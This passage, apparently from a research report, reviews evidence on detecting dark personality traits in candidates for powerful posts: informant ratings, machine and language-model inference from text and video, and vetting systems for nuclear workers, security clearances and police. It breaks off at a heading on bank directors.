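| 199 prisoners in Germany | Prison staff | .44 | .36 | .32 |
| 91 leaders in Germany and Hungary | Their subordinates | .26 | .44 | .34 |
| 145 American students | Strangers on Facebook | .09 | .18 | .12 |

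Across all the studies, agreement on psychopathy and Machiavellianism rose with how well the rater knew the person. Agreement on narcissism also tended to rise, but not reliably, perhaps because narcissistic people show off to everyone. The evidence on complete strangers is thin, since for psychopathy and Machiavellianism it comes only from the Facebook study.

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, found for personality in general that frequent contact with someone makes a rater only moderately more accurate, and that large gains need a close relationship. This is a problem for employers, because the people who know a candidate best are partners and close friends, who also have the most reason to protect the candidate.

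None of the samples consisted of job applicants. If applicants rated themselves too favourably while their colleagues answered honestly, the two sets of ratings would agree less. The correlations still show that informants pick up much of what people will admit about themselves when they have nothing to gain by hiding it.

Two sets of ratings can also rank people in a similar order but differ in level. The 2011 study by Miller, Jones and Lynam, mentioned earlier, found considerable agreement on psychopathy, but Walker and MacCann cite work by Miller and colleagues from the same year as showing that people rated themselves less psychopathic than their informants did. A cut-off based on informant reports would therefore miss some people when applied to self-ratings.

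In an earlier example, a first questionnaire missed 22 callous candidates, 18 of them skilled fakers, and a second caught only about 5 of the 22. If colleagues recognised 60 per cent of callous people, however well those people fake on questionnaires, they would identify about 13 of the 22. Some skilled fakers will fool their colleagues too. But in Paulhus's seven-week study, the students who overrated themselves lost their group's good opinion, so a false impression seems harder to keep up among people who meet regularly.

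### Predicting job performance

Connelly and Ones combined data on 44,178 people from 263 samples. They found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance better than the person's own ratings, and improved the prediction when added to them. Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, reached the same conclusion for the Big Five, and found that self-ratings added little to observers' ratings.

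Colleagues' ratings might predict job performance better than self-ratings because colleagues see only how someone behaves at work, which is what matters for performance, or because they see the whole personality more clearly than the person does. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* (2012) favours the second explanation. Except for openness, what only colleagues noticed did not improve the prediction beyond what all kinds of raters agreed on. People who overrated their own agreeableness and conscientiousness also performed worse at work.

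A large gap between how candidates describe themselves and how their colleagues describe them could therefore be a warning sign. But in hiring, ordinary applicants also present themselves favorably, so many harmless people would show a gap.

The advantage of observer ratings may be partly spurious. Supervisors usually judge performance, and they hear the same office gossip as the colleagues who rate personality, so a person's reputation can affect both ratings. These studies also cover ordinary traits and performance rather than dark traits. For dark traits, *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, a meta-analytic review, recommends using several informants and following people over time.

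### Charisma and performance in seven companies

Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) assessed 203 managers and executives from seven companies in the United States that Babiak worked for as a consultant. He scored each participant on the PCL-R from interviews, personnel records, observation at work, and conversations with their bosses, peers and subordinates.

The average psychopathy score was 3.6 out of 40, and 80 per cent of the participants scored 3 or less, but nine scored 25 or more. The companies also had annual appraisals, mostly written by the immediate boss, and 360-degree reviews, in which five to ten people who work with an employee anonymously rate that employee's skills. Each was available for between 130 and 140 of the participants. The table shows how the ratings correlated with psychopathy scores.

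| What the company rated | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Communication skills | .33 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 |
| Creativity and innovation | .27 |
| Leadership skills | .04 |
| Management style | −.49 |
| Being a team player | −.71 |
| Boss's performance appraisal | −.41 |

Among the nine highest scorers, even the favourable side shrank. They outscored the rest only on communication and did worse on everything else.

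The correlations may be too high, because Babiak scored everyone himself and had heard from colleagues who may also have filled in the 360-degree forms. Babiak and colleagues kept the company's ratings separate from the PCL-R scoring, but they couldn't arrange a second rater. Since most participants scored 3 or less, the correlations also partly reflect small differences between people who aren't psychopathic.

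Psychopathy scores in this study were unrelated to rank (r = .02), contrary to the popular claim that it shows psychopathic people rise to the top. Seven of the nine highest scorers (78 per cent) held management posts, the same percentage as in the whole sample. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls the evidence on psychopathy in business tentative, but still reports that the high scorers tended to hold higher positions.

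### Ratings from above, beside and below

Many people believe that dark leaders charm their superiors and mistreat their subordinates. A proper test would compare superiors' and subordinates' ratings of the same leaders. Babiak and colleagues combined the answers of everyone who filled in the 360-degree forms, so their data can't separate subordinates from peers, though they can separate the immediate boss from the executives who decided which employees had high potential.

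Immediate bosses gave worse appraisals to people with higher psychopathy scores. Despite these appraisals, executives were neither more nor less likely to pick people with high scores as future leaders. Babiak and colleagues think that psychopathic people manipulate decision-makers, and that executives who rely on gut feeling can mistake grandiosity for confidence. But with only nine high scorers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

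The 2012 meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues also gives little support to the idea that superiors are easily charmed. It found slightly negative correlations between dark traits and job performance, which supervisors often rate. If employees with dark traits generally won over their bosses, those correlations should be positive, unless the charm only made up for worse work.

The evidence for the other half of the claim is better. High scorers did badly in 360-degree ratings of management style, which covered sensitivity to others and the ability to resolve staff problems, and of teamwork, which covered sharing credit and information. This shows that people around them found them hard to work with, but not how much of the harm fell on subordinates.

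Subordinates can recognise dark traits in their leaders to some extent. Their ratings of narcissism correlated with the leaders' own at .20, .38 and .44 in the three leadership samples that Rico-Bordera and colleagues included. In the one sample that measured psychopathy, the correlation was only .26. The leaders may have hidden their callousness from subordinates or denied it on the questionnaire, and the correlation doesn't show which.

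A boss can judge whether a candidate meets targets, but only the people the candidate has managed can report how they were treated when the boss wasn't there.

### How informants fail

Informants can lie as easily as candidates can. In Walker and MacCann's experiment, some students rated themselves and others rated a friend of their own age and sex. Both groups got the same kinds of instructions. The table shows how many standard deviations scores moved when students imagined that they or their friend wanted the job.

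| Scale | Rating themselves | Rating a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (Dirty Dozen) | −0.85 | −0.88 |
| Machiavellianism (Dirty Dozen) | −0.62 | −0.71 |
| Narcissism (Dirty Dozen) | −0.52 | −0.48 |
| Antisocial tendencies (Levenson) | −1.16 | −1.19 |
| Callousness (Levenson) | −0.30 | −0.86 |
| Egocentricity (Levenson) | −0.27 | −0.94 |
| Machiavellianism (Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory) | +1.42 | +0.62 |

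Walker and MacCann report larger figures for friends' psychopathy (−1.21) and antisocial tendencies (−1.35), but these don't match their reported averages and spreads, so the table gives values recalculated from the averages and spreads. Results for self and friend were generally similar, except that students helped the friend far more than themselves on callousness and egocentricity. People may find it easier to vouch for a friend's kindness than to claim to be kind themselves. For screeners, extra help does the most harm on these two scales because they are the closest to ruthlessness.

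As with self-ratings, the experiment doesn't show how often people would do this in real life. A real referee might worry that a bad hire would hurt their own reputation. Walker and MacCann cite a 2017 study by König and colleagues in which supervisors could also raise their ratings of employees.

Informants can also be too kind without meaning to deceive. In a 2020 study by Beckmann and colleagues that Walker and MacCann cite, informants rated people more favourably than those people rated themselves on all the Big Five traits. The difference was larger for partners, friends and family than for people from work. Other studies have found the opposite, and a 2019 meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues found almost no average difference. Walker and MacCann suggest that informants give the benefit of the doubt on traits they can't observe, such as a lack of remorse.

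When candidates choose their own referees, they can leave out everyone they have harmed. Suppose a manager has mistreated two of his ten former subordinates. An employer who picked three of the ten at random would have a 53 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the two. If the manager picked the three, the chance would be close to zero, and he wouldn't need to lie or ask anyone else to.

Some people who know about the harm will keep quiet. Subordinates who still work for the candidate depend on that person for pay and promotion. Former subordinates are safer, but perhaps not if the candidate is about to gain power over their field. Fear of reprisal may therefore be strongest for the posts where screening matters most. Employers may also keep quiet because they could be sued. Two of the high scorers in the study by Babiak and colleagues took legal action against their companies after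 being placed on probation. Walker and MacCann point out that an employer may even write a glowing reference to get rid of someone.

A rival or a disgruntled former employee has a motive to make an innocent candidate look bad, and could raise the candidate's scores a lot. When students imagined that a friend wanted to avoid a job, they raised the friend's average psychopathy score on the Dirty Dozen from 1.73 to 4.38 out of 5. Honest scores are usually near the bottom of the scale, so one hostile rater can raise an average much further than one friendly rater can lower it.

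In 360-degree reviews, colleagues who rate each other can trade good ratings, even without an explicit agreement. Employees often help choose their raters, as most participants did in the companies that Babiak and colleagues studied. Even so, participants with higher psychopathy scores got poor ratings for teamwork. Anonymity may have made their colleagues more candid. But those reviews were meant for training, and raters may be more lenient when they know a promotion is at stake.

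### A workable procedure

The best informants are people who worked closely with the candidate, including former subordinates as well as peers and bosses. An employer can ask the candidate for the organisation charts or project teams of the last two or three jobs and choose the informants itself. Official background investigators, whose work a later section describes, also interview people the candidate didn't name. Former colleagues are easier to approach than current ones, because many candidates haven't told their current employer that they are looking for another job.

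The next decision is how many people to ask. Suppose any two colleagues' ratings of the same person correlate at .30. The reliability of the average of k ratings is then (k × .30) / (1 + (k − 1) × .30). Reliability is the expected correlation between this average and the average from another group of the same size. The table shows this reliability and the chance of reaching at least one of the two mistreated subordinates in the earlier example.

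| People asked | Reliability of the average | Chance of reaching a mistreated subordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .30 | 20% |
| 3 | .56 | 53% |
| 5 | .68 | 78% |
| 8 | .77 | 98% |

About eight people would be enough in this example, but more would be needed if the candidate has managed large teams. The employer should read the individual answers as well as the average. If seven people rate a manager's callousness at 1 out of 5 and the one he bullied rates it at 5, the average is 1.5, which looks harmless.

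Rejecting a candidate because of one bad rating would be unfair. If 5 per cent of raters are hostile for reasons of their own, about 34 per cent of innocent candidates will have at least one hostile rater among eight, but only about 6 per cent will have two or more. If the employer ignored every accusation made by only one person, though, it would miss many real cases. Even if both mistreated subordinates in the example were willing to talk, the employer would reach both only 62 per cent of the time. A single serious accusation is a reason to ask more people, and the candidate should have a chance to answer it.

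Questions about specific conduct are probably more useful than personality ratings. A friendly referee can change a rating of callousness from 3 to 1 without feeling dishonest. It is harder for them to answer no to "Have you ever seen this person threaten someone who disagreed with them?" if they have seen it. A yes also gives the employer something to check, such as a date, a witness or a complaint. Such questions may not make people honest, though, since checkable questions didn't reduce candidates' intentions to fake in the imagined interviews described earlier.

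Full anonymity encourages frankness but prevents follow-up questions. As a compromise, an outside assessor can know who said what and pass the answers on without names. With fewer than about five raters, the candidate could often guess the source anyway. In a small team, even a description of an incident can reveal who reported it, so the assessor should ask each person what the employer may repeat.

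Sending the requests on the same day, without telling the raters who else will answer, would make it harder for them to agree on a story. It would also give the candidate less time to contact them.

Researchers have tested only parts of this procedure, and none of the studies described here tested all of it on real job candidates.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Ask people who know the candidate well | Tested: agreement on psychopathy and Machiavellianism is higher, though not among applicants |
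| Use informants as well as self-ratings | Tested for ordinary traits and job performance, but not for dark traits and serious abuse |
| Let the employer choose the informants | Reasoned |
| Include former subordinates | Reasoned: studies of leaders show only that subordinates recognise dark traits to some extent |
| Ask about eight people | Reasoned from the calculations above; the companies studied by Babiak and colleagues used five to ten |
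| Keep names from the employer | Partly supported: anonymous raters gave people with higher psychopathy scores poor ratings, but without a comparison group who gave their names |
| Ask about specific conduct | Reasoned |
| Investigate single accusations before acting | Reasoned |

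## Inferring dark traits by machine from language, video and behaviour

Asking eight former colleagues about a candidate takes time, and some will not answer. A program can process thousands of posts or score a recorded interview within minutes. Researchers have tried to estimate personality this way for more than a decade, but most of their programs estimate the Big Five and few estimate dark traits.

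### How a program learns to score a trait

To build such a program, researchers first collect material from a group of people, such as everything they have posted on a social network. They then give each person a label, the score the program should learn to reproduce. The label usually comes from a questionnaire the person filled in.

Next, the researchers turn the material into numbers. A common tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), calculates what share of a person's words expresses anger, refers to death or falls into dozens of other categories. Training means finding the weights that turn these numbers into scores as close as possible to the labels. A made-up result with only two categories might be:

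psychopathy score = 1.5 + 0.4 × (swear words per 100 words) − 0.2 × (words of thanks per 100 words)

Someone who uses two swear words and one word of thanks per 100 words would score 2.1.

Real models use hundreds or thousands of weights, enough to match almost any set of labels by chance. Researchers therefore test a model on people whose labels were not used to train it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the people into ten groups, train on nine, predict the scores of the tenth, and repeat this for each group. The result shows how well the model works on new people of the same kind in the same situation. Researchers need a fresh sample to find out whether it works on other kinds of people or in other situations.

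### Posts on social media

In an early attempt in 2012, Sumner, Byers and colleagues compared the Dark Triad scores of 2,927 Twitter users with their profiles and language. Some links were reliable, but the researchers concluded that the predictions were imperfect for individuals and might be more useful for large groups. In *The dark side of Facebook*, published a year later, Garcia and Sikström analysed the status updates of 304 people. The content predicted self-reported psychopathy and narcissism, and people high in these traits wrote odder and more negative posts.

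In *Studying the Dark Triad of Personality through Twitter Behavior* (2016), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Carpenter and colleagues used 536,579 tweets by 491 Americans to test how well Twitter behaviour predicts scores on the Dirty Dozen, a self-report questionnaire that measures the Dark Triad. In ten-fold cross-validation, predicted and self-reported scores correlated at about .25 for each trait. The correlation was .14 to .16 for a simpler model that used only the frequency of single words, and .04 or less for one that used only the profile picture.

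A correlation of .25 means that the predictions shared about 6 per cent of their variation with the questionnaire scores. In the studies that Rico-Bordera and colleagues pooled, people's self-ratings correlated at .41 to .47 with ratings by others, most of whom knew them, and at .09 to .18 with ratings by strangers on Facebook. The program seems to do better than a stranger and worse than an acquaintance, though the samples and questionnaires differed.

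The Twitter predictions relied on weak clues, none of which correlated with a trait at more than .19. People higher in psychopathy wrote more about death, fights, crime and the police. Narcissistic people wrote cheerfully about television and their weekend plans, and were more likely to smile in their profile pictures. Machiavellianism correlated with the fewest clues, one of which was a slight tendency to write more thank-you messages.

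A newer study, *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025), found even less. It covered almost 57,000 comments by 114 Reddit users who had also filled in a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits. The researchers measured 219 features of the comments, including how insulting, angry or ironic they were. No dark trait significantly predicted how toxic a person's comments were or any other feature of their language. With 114 people, a single test would detect a true correlation of .25 about three times in four, and less often after correction for multiple tests. The study therefore doesn't rule out links as weak as those on Twitter.

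On Reddit, people who reported writing uncivil comments used noticeably more negative and emotional language, but so did people who reported being the target of such comments. A program that looks for angry words may therefore flag the victim of a quarrel as well as the person who started it.

The Reddit data also show why employers should distrust claims such as "80 per cent accurate" about a program. Cerulli and colleagues counted people as having a trait if they scored more than one standard deviation above the average. By that rule, 19 of the 114 were high in psychopathy as the questionnaire measured it, so a program that never flagged anyone would classify 83 per cent of the group correctly.

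### Automated video interviews

In an automated video interview, the candidate records answers to set questions and software scores the recording. One vendor had conducted more than a million of these interviews by mid-2019, according to *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (Hickman, Bosch and colleagues, 2021), which reports one of the most thorough tests of the method. The study used mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples, one of online workers and two of students. Its software measured the words people used, features of the voice such as pitch and loudness, and movements of the head and face.

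The models were trained on two kinds of label: the person's own rating on the Big Five, and the average rating by several trained observers who had watched the video. To test whether the same person would get similar scores each time, another 99 students took the interview twice, about two weeks apart on average. The table gives the average correlations.

| Test | Models trained on self-ratings | Models trained on observers' ratings |
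|---|---|---|
| Predicted score with label, new people from the same sample | .12 | .40 |
| Predicted score with label, people from the other samples | .08 | .37 |
| First interview with second interview | .46 | .50 |

The models could reproduce an observer's impression, for some traits about as well as another single observer would, but they could hardly predict how people described themselves. The observers' impressions were also only loosely related to the self-ratings, with average correlations from .09 for conscientiousness to .33 for extraversion.

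A model that imitates interviewers shares their weaknesses. If interviewers warm to confident narcissists, as many people do at a first meeting, the model will learn to score narcissists favourably and will apply that bias to every applicant. Results were also poor for agreeableness, the Big Five trait that covers kindness and cooperation. When Hickman and colleagues scored two interviews with each of 99 students, using models trained on different samples, the agreeableness scores correlated at only .19, compared with .66 for extraversion.

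Stevenor and colleagues applied models trained on low-stakes interviews to 107 interviews where applicants had something to gain. The models' scores were closer to interviewers' ratings than to applicants' own ratings or those of their references. For every trait except emotional stability, the scores also correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke, so talkative candidates could score better without trying to.

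### Language models without special training

A large language model can score a text from a description of the task, without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot inference. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* used a prompt that described GPT-4o as an expert psychologist, listed the components of each Big Five trait, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each.

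The results depend heavily on the text. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the models' ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings at .29 to .33. It also cites a study by Piastra and Catellani in which GPT-4 reached about .25 to .40. According to 360info, that study covered more than 2,400 student essays and the posts of nearly 300 users of X. GPT-4's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right.

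*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews a study in which 600 Americans talked to a language model. GPT-4's personality scores correlated with the participants' self-ratings at about .45 when the conversation was meant to assess personality, and were least accurate when the model acted as an assistant. The paper also reviews a study in which most results were null or negative.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models score transcripts of 555 research interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the scores with results from a ten-item questionnaire and concluded that the models had limited ability to infer personality from natural speech.

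The most favourable evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven models scored people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-ratings at least as well as other people's ratings usually do, and the average of all seven models' scores agreed best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan, older methods of text analysis did much worse.

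However, these participants were sharing their private thoughts with researchers, while job applicants choose their words to make an impression. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, zero-shot scoring was the least accurate approach, and accuracy rose as the researchers customised the model to the task.

All these studies of language models measured the Big Five. The much stronger models released since then may detect clues that GPT-4 missed. But no model can find evidence of callousness in a text that contains none, and nobody has yet shown that language models can identify dark traits in real applicants.

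### What a correlation of .3 would catch

Suppose 1,000 candidates supply text, and the scores inferred from it correlate at .30 with measured scores on a dark trait. Both sets of scores follow bell curves. The screener wants to find the 50 candidates with the highest measured scores and flags the 100 with the highest inferred scores.

The 50 people average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean on the measured trait. With a correlation of .30, their inferred scores average 0.30 × 2.06 = 0.62 above the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.95. The cut-off for the top 10 per cent is 1.28, which is about 0.7 of these standard deviations above the group's average. About 24 per cent of the group, or 12 of the 50, would score above the cut-off. The table shows the same calculation for other correlations.

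| Correlation | Where a study found it | Caught, of 50 | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flagging at random | 5 | 95 |
| .08 | Video interviews and self-rated Big Five, other samples | 7 | 93 |
| .25 | Twitter posts and self-rated dark traits | 11 | 89 |
| .30 | Facebook posts and self-rated Big Five | 12 | 88 |
| .45 | Conversations meant to assess personality, Big Five | 17 | 83 |

Even at .45, the screener would miss about two thirds of the people they want to find, and five out of six flagged candidates would be false positives. A low inferred score is therefore weak evidence that someone is harmless.

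### What the labels teach the model

The calculation measures success against the label, which is usually a self-report. If the only error in questionnaire scores is random, a study will understate how well the model detects the real trait. For instance, if the questionnaire correlated at .70 with true callousness, a model that correlated at .30 with the questionnaire could correlate at about .43 with callousness itself (.30 divided by .70).

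Deliberate concealment can make a model look more accurate than it is. If a callous man denies it on the questionnaire and writes politely in public, he gets a low label and a low prediction, and the study counts the prediction as correct. If he denies it but writes cruelly, a model that gives weight to the cruelty will be marked wrong, and training will reduce that weight. The model therefore learns to recognise people who admit to being callous. A questionnaire would catch these people anyway, so the model is least useful for finding candidates who hide the trait, which is what the screener most needs it to do.

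In most of the studies above, participants were not competing for a job, so outright concealment was probably rare. Labels collected from real applicants would be less accurate, because most applicants would make themselves look better in their answers.

Ratings by former subordinates, PCL-R scores and records of proven misconduct would be better labels, but they are expensive to collect. High scorers are also rare. Only 8 of the 203 managers and executives whom Babiak and colleagues assessed on the PCL-R scored 30 or more, far too few for a model to learn what such people have in common. The cheaper studies also have too few high scorers. The top 5 per cent of the 491 Twitter users is about 25 people, so the model learned mostly from differences between ordinary people.

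### New groups and chatbot-written answers

Employers usually buy a model that someone else has trained. Some vendors let employers use it with interview questions that were not part of the training, as Hickman and colleagues point out. In their tests, models trained on observers' ratings lost only a little accuracy on new samples, but all the samples were mock interviews with students and online workers. Real applicants may be more motivated and behave differently, which *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* gives as its reason for training models on real applicants instead.

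A model that relies on topics is likely to transfer badly. On Twitter, words about fire, police and victims correlated with psychopathy, so a model trained on those tweets might give a firefighter a higher psychopathy score for writing about work. The words people use to express anger or sarcasm also change, so a model trained on posts from 2016 would need retraining.

Candidates can now ask a chatbot to write or polish their text, which then reflects the chatbot's habits more than their own. No study described here tested how much this reduces accuracy. In the example with a correlation of .30, suppose that 25 of the 50 people with the highest scores have a chatbot write answers that read like an average person's. With the same cut-off, the screen will flag none of these 25 and about 6 of the others, so the number caught falls from 12 to about 6.

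If a candidate reads a chatbot's answers aloud in a recorded interview, the software will score the chatbot's words together with the candidate's voice and face.

### Errors that differ between groups

Men scored higher than women on psychopathy in the Twitter study, with a correlation of .21 between the trait and being male. A model that only guessed the writer's sex from their language could therefore do almost as well as the full model, which reached a correlation of .25. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting only the part of each score that age and sex didn't explain. An employer who uses a model without that adjustment may be marking candidates down for being young men.

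A model can also be more accurate for some people than for others. Peters and Matz found that language models judged several traits more accurately for women and younger people. If the correlation were .35 for women and .25 for men, flagging the top 10 per cent of each group would catch about 27 per cent of the women with the highest true scores but only about 21 per cent of the men. In video interviews, speech-recognition errors could add to the problem, because mistakes in transcribing an accent will affect the personality score.

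### Private messages and decisions at work

Years of private messages should be harder to fake than a test, because a candidate can prepare for an hour of questions but can't easily rewrite thousands of messages sent before the job existed. Messages also go to people with different amounts of power, so an assessor could compare how someone writes to a boss and to an assistant. Decisions at work, such as who gets credit or blame, have the further advantage that a manager who wants to seem generous has to give something up.

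More material also makes scores more stable. In Hickman and colleagues' study, scores from one interview correlated at about .50 with scores from another. The average score from ten equally informative samples of a person's speech would have a reliability of about .91. But a person who always hides the same trait will also get a stable score.

There is little direct evidence that such records reveal dark traits. Twitter posts are public, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues warn that people use them to present themselves well. Reddit comments, which people usually write under a pseudonym, are closer to private speech, yet Cerulli and colleagues found no reliable link between them and dark traits. The study of 600 Americans also suggests that text people write for a practical purpose may reveal less about their personality than text meant to reveal it. No study described here predicted which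 people later abused power by using years of their private messages or decisions at work, with labels from subordinates or from proven misconduct.

Several practical problems would remain even if the method worked. A careful schemer who expects monitoring can move sensitive conversations to the telephone. A manager who had to dismiss 50 people as part of the job may look ruthless in the records. An employer has such records only for its own staff, so the method is more realistic for promotions than for outside candidates. The law also determines whether the employer may use them.

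Searching the messages for evidence of specific acts is probably more useful than inferring a trait from their style. Cerulli and colleagues found that language reflected conduct more reliably than personality. A language model could search a large archive for threats, demands to hide information or lies to different people about the same event, and an investigator could then read those messages in context. The candidate could explain or dispute a specific message, but could hardly do so with a score built from word frequencies.

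## Vetting in existing high-risk jobs and what the law allows

Employers filling jobs where one person could cause a disaster look mainly for specific acts, such as crimes, lies on a form or threats to colleagues, and rarely rely on a personality score. Some keep checking for as long as the person holds the job. The table compares the rules for five kinds of job.

| Post | Evidence | Who decides | How often | Appeal |
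|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons and materials (Department of Energy) | Security file, supervisor's report, medical examination, psychological test and interview, drug and alcohol tests | Senior manager of the site, or a delegate | Yearly, with the psychological test every third year | Hearing before a judge, then an under secretary |
| US military nuclear weapons | Security investigation, personnel and health records, interview, drug tests | Certifying official, usually the person's commander | Constant observation | A more senior official reviews a permanent removal |
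| US security clearance | Questionnaire, records, interviews with the candidate and people who know them | Government adjudicators | Continuous automated record checks | Written reply, usually with a hearing or an appeal board |
| Police officer in California | At least two psychological tests, interview, personal history | Police department, on a psychologist's or psychiatrist's advice | Normally once | Candidate can submit a second opinion |
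| Director of a large euro-area bank | Questionnaire, CV, criminal record, sometimes an interview | European Central Bank | On appointment, and again if new facts emerge | Review board, then the EU courts |

### Nuclear weapons

The Department of Energy runs the Human Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear explosives or have access to the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material. According to eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, the US government's online copy of the rule, candidates must first hold a "Q" clearance, which allows access to top secret information. Every year, a supervisor reports on what they have personally seen of the worker, a doctor reviews the worker's health, a psychologist interviews the worker and a security specialist rereads their file. Staff must also report worrying behaviour by colleagues. People in some posts may have to take a polygraph, despite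 its weaknesses.

The rule defines reliability as the ability to follow safety and security rules. Its warning signs include deceit, threats, aggression towards colleagues, repeated money trouble, drug use and signs of stress. A callous person who is calm, sober and punctual might show none of them, so the programme is better suited to finding impulsive or troubled people than patient manipulators.

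The department explicitly puts safety ahead of fairness to the individual, so officials must decide against a person if there is any doubt about their eligibility. If the site manager revokes an employee's certification, the employee has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. At the hearing, the employee has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it, and the judge may not consider evidence that the employee has since reformed. The rule provides no such hearing for candidates the department never certified.

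Other parts of the rule reduce the harm from a false alarm. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off sensitive work at once, but the temporary removal alone is not a reason to cut their pay. Before adding a post to the programme, managers must check whether physical or administrative controls could make the post less dangerous, and adopt them where practicable.

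The programme's legal basis may lapse because the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set the rule to expire on July 13, 2031, unless the department extends it. The department planned to withdraw this change if it received significant objections.

The armed forces have a similar system, set out in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022). *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a guide from the recruitment site ClearanceJobs, describes how it works. A certifying official reads the nominee's security investigation, personnel file and health records, then interviews them. After certification, the official and others must observe the person frequently and consistently. People in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations. The Air Force's version of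 the manual, also titled *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, now has simpler procedures intended to help certifying officials decide more efficiently.

Both systems have had failures that better tests would not have prevented. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program* (2015) describes a nuclear transport mission in July 2011 that included an agent temporarily removed from the programme. At least one official asked for the agent to be kept off the mission, but the person in charge only ordered the agent to stay away from restricted duties. The agent disobeyed, gained access to a weapons facility and signed a receipt for its contents. Officials said that the agent never took physical possession of the contents and was never unescorted in the storage area.

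The programme had identified the agent as someone who should not have access, but the operations centre could not see who was certified. Officials also took five days to open an investigation, although department policy gave them 24 hours to establish the facts. In the military system, the Air Force discovered in 2014 that dozens of missile launch officers in Montana, whom their commanders had certified as reliable, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

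### Security clearances and continuous vetting

An applicant for a US security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about jobs, addresses, debts, crimes, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with records and, for higher clearances, interview former colleagues and neighbours, including people the applicant didn't name. Government adjudicators weigh the results against 13 published guidelines. One covers personal conduct, including dishonesty and rule-breaking, but none specifically covers callousness or manipulation.

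Until recently, agencies repeated the investigation every five to ten years. The weakness became clear in 2013, when a contractor with a secret clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. His background report had left out that an earlier arrest was for shooting out a car's tyres, and his clearance was not due for renewal for years.

Agencies have largely replaced repeat investigations with continuous vetting. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting* explains that computers check criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records for as long as a person is eligible for a clearance. When the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) receives an alert, its staff decide whether it is valid and worth investigating. They may help the person resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. A related service, Rap Back, notifies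 the agency when someone whose fingerprints are on file is arrested. DCSA (2026) extended it to more contractor staff in February.

The agency stopped nearly all of the old repeat investigations at the end of June 2026, according to *Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), a progress report by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that contractor staff instead update their questionnaire every five years.

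Continuous checking produces a lot of work for investigators. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board's blog, puts the rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people per quarter. ExecutiveGov reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly 25% of the total. That implies a total of about 3.8 million people, who would generate about 43,000 new alerts every quarter at that rate. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Some contractor employees could not move to new positions because their alerts were unresolved.

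The council also estimates that about 80 per cent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. They start after a preliminary decision based on partial checks, such as fingerprints. An organisation that copied this practice for a very powerful post would lose much of the benefit of a thorough investigation.

### Police officers

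Most US states require new police officers to pass a psychological evaluation. In California, a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist gives the candidate at least two written tests, one to detect abnormal behaviour and one to measure ordinary personality. The evaluator also interviews the candidate and reads their personal history. The department makes the final decision. A candidate whom the evaluator finds unsuitable can pay for an independent evaluation, which the department must consider but need not accept.

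The evaluation normally happens once, so it can't detect how an officer changes after years of holding power. Departments can order another evaluation if an officer's behaviour raises concerns. There is some evidence that the tests are useful. Sellbom, Fischler and Ben-Porath (2007), in *Identifying MMPI-2 Predictors of Police Officer Integrity and Misconduct*, found that some scales of a clinical inventory were related to male officers' later misconduct. Such studies can follow only the people departments hired, so they provide little information about candidates who failed the evaluation.

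Past conduct also predicts future conduct among police officers. In *The Wandering Officer*, Grunwald and Rappaport (2020) used 30 years of records on about 98,000 officers in Florida. Officers who had been fired by one department were more likely than other officers to be fired from their next job or to face a complaint about their moral character. Departments still hired them, and in a typical year about 3 per cent of the officers working in the state had been fired from an earlier police job.

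Cleveland's police hired an officer without reading the personnel file from his previous department, which had concluded in 2012 that he was unfit for the job. He had resigned from that department, and in 2014, as a Cleveland officer, he shot and killed a 12-year-old boy.

### Bank directors

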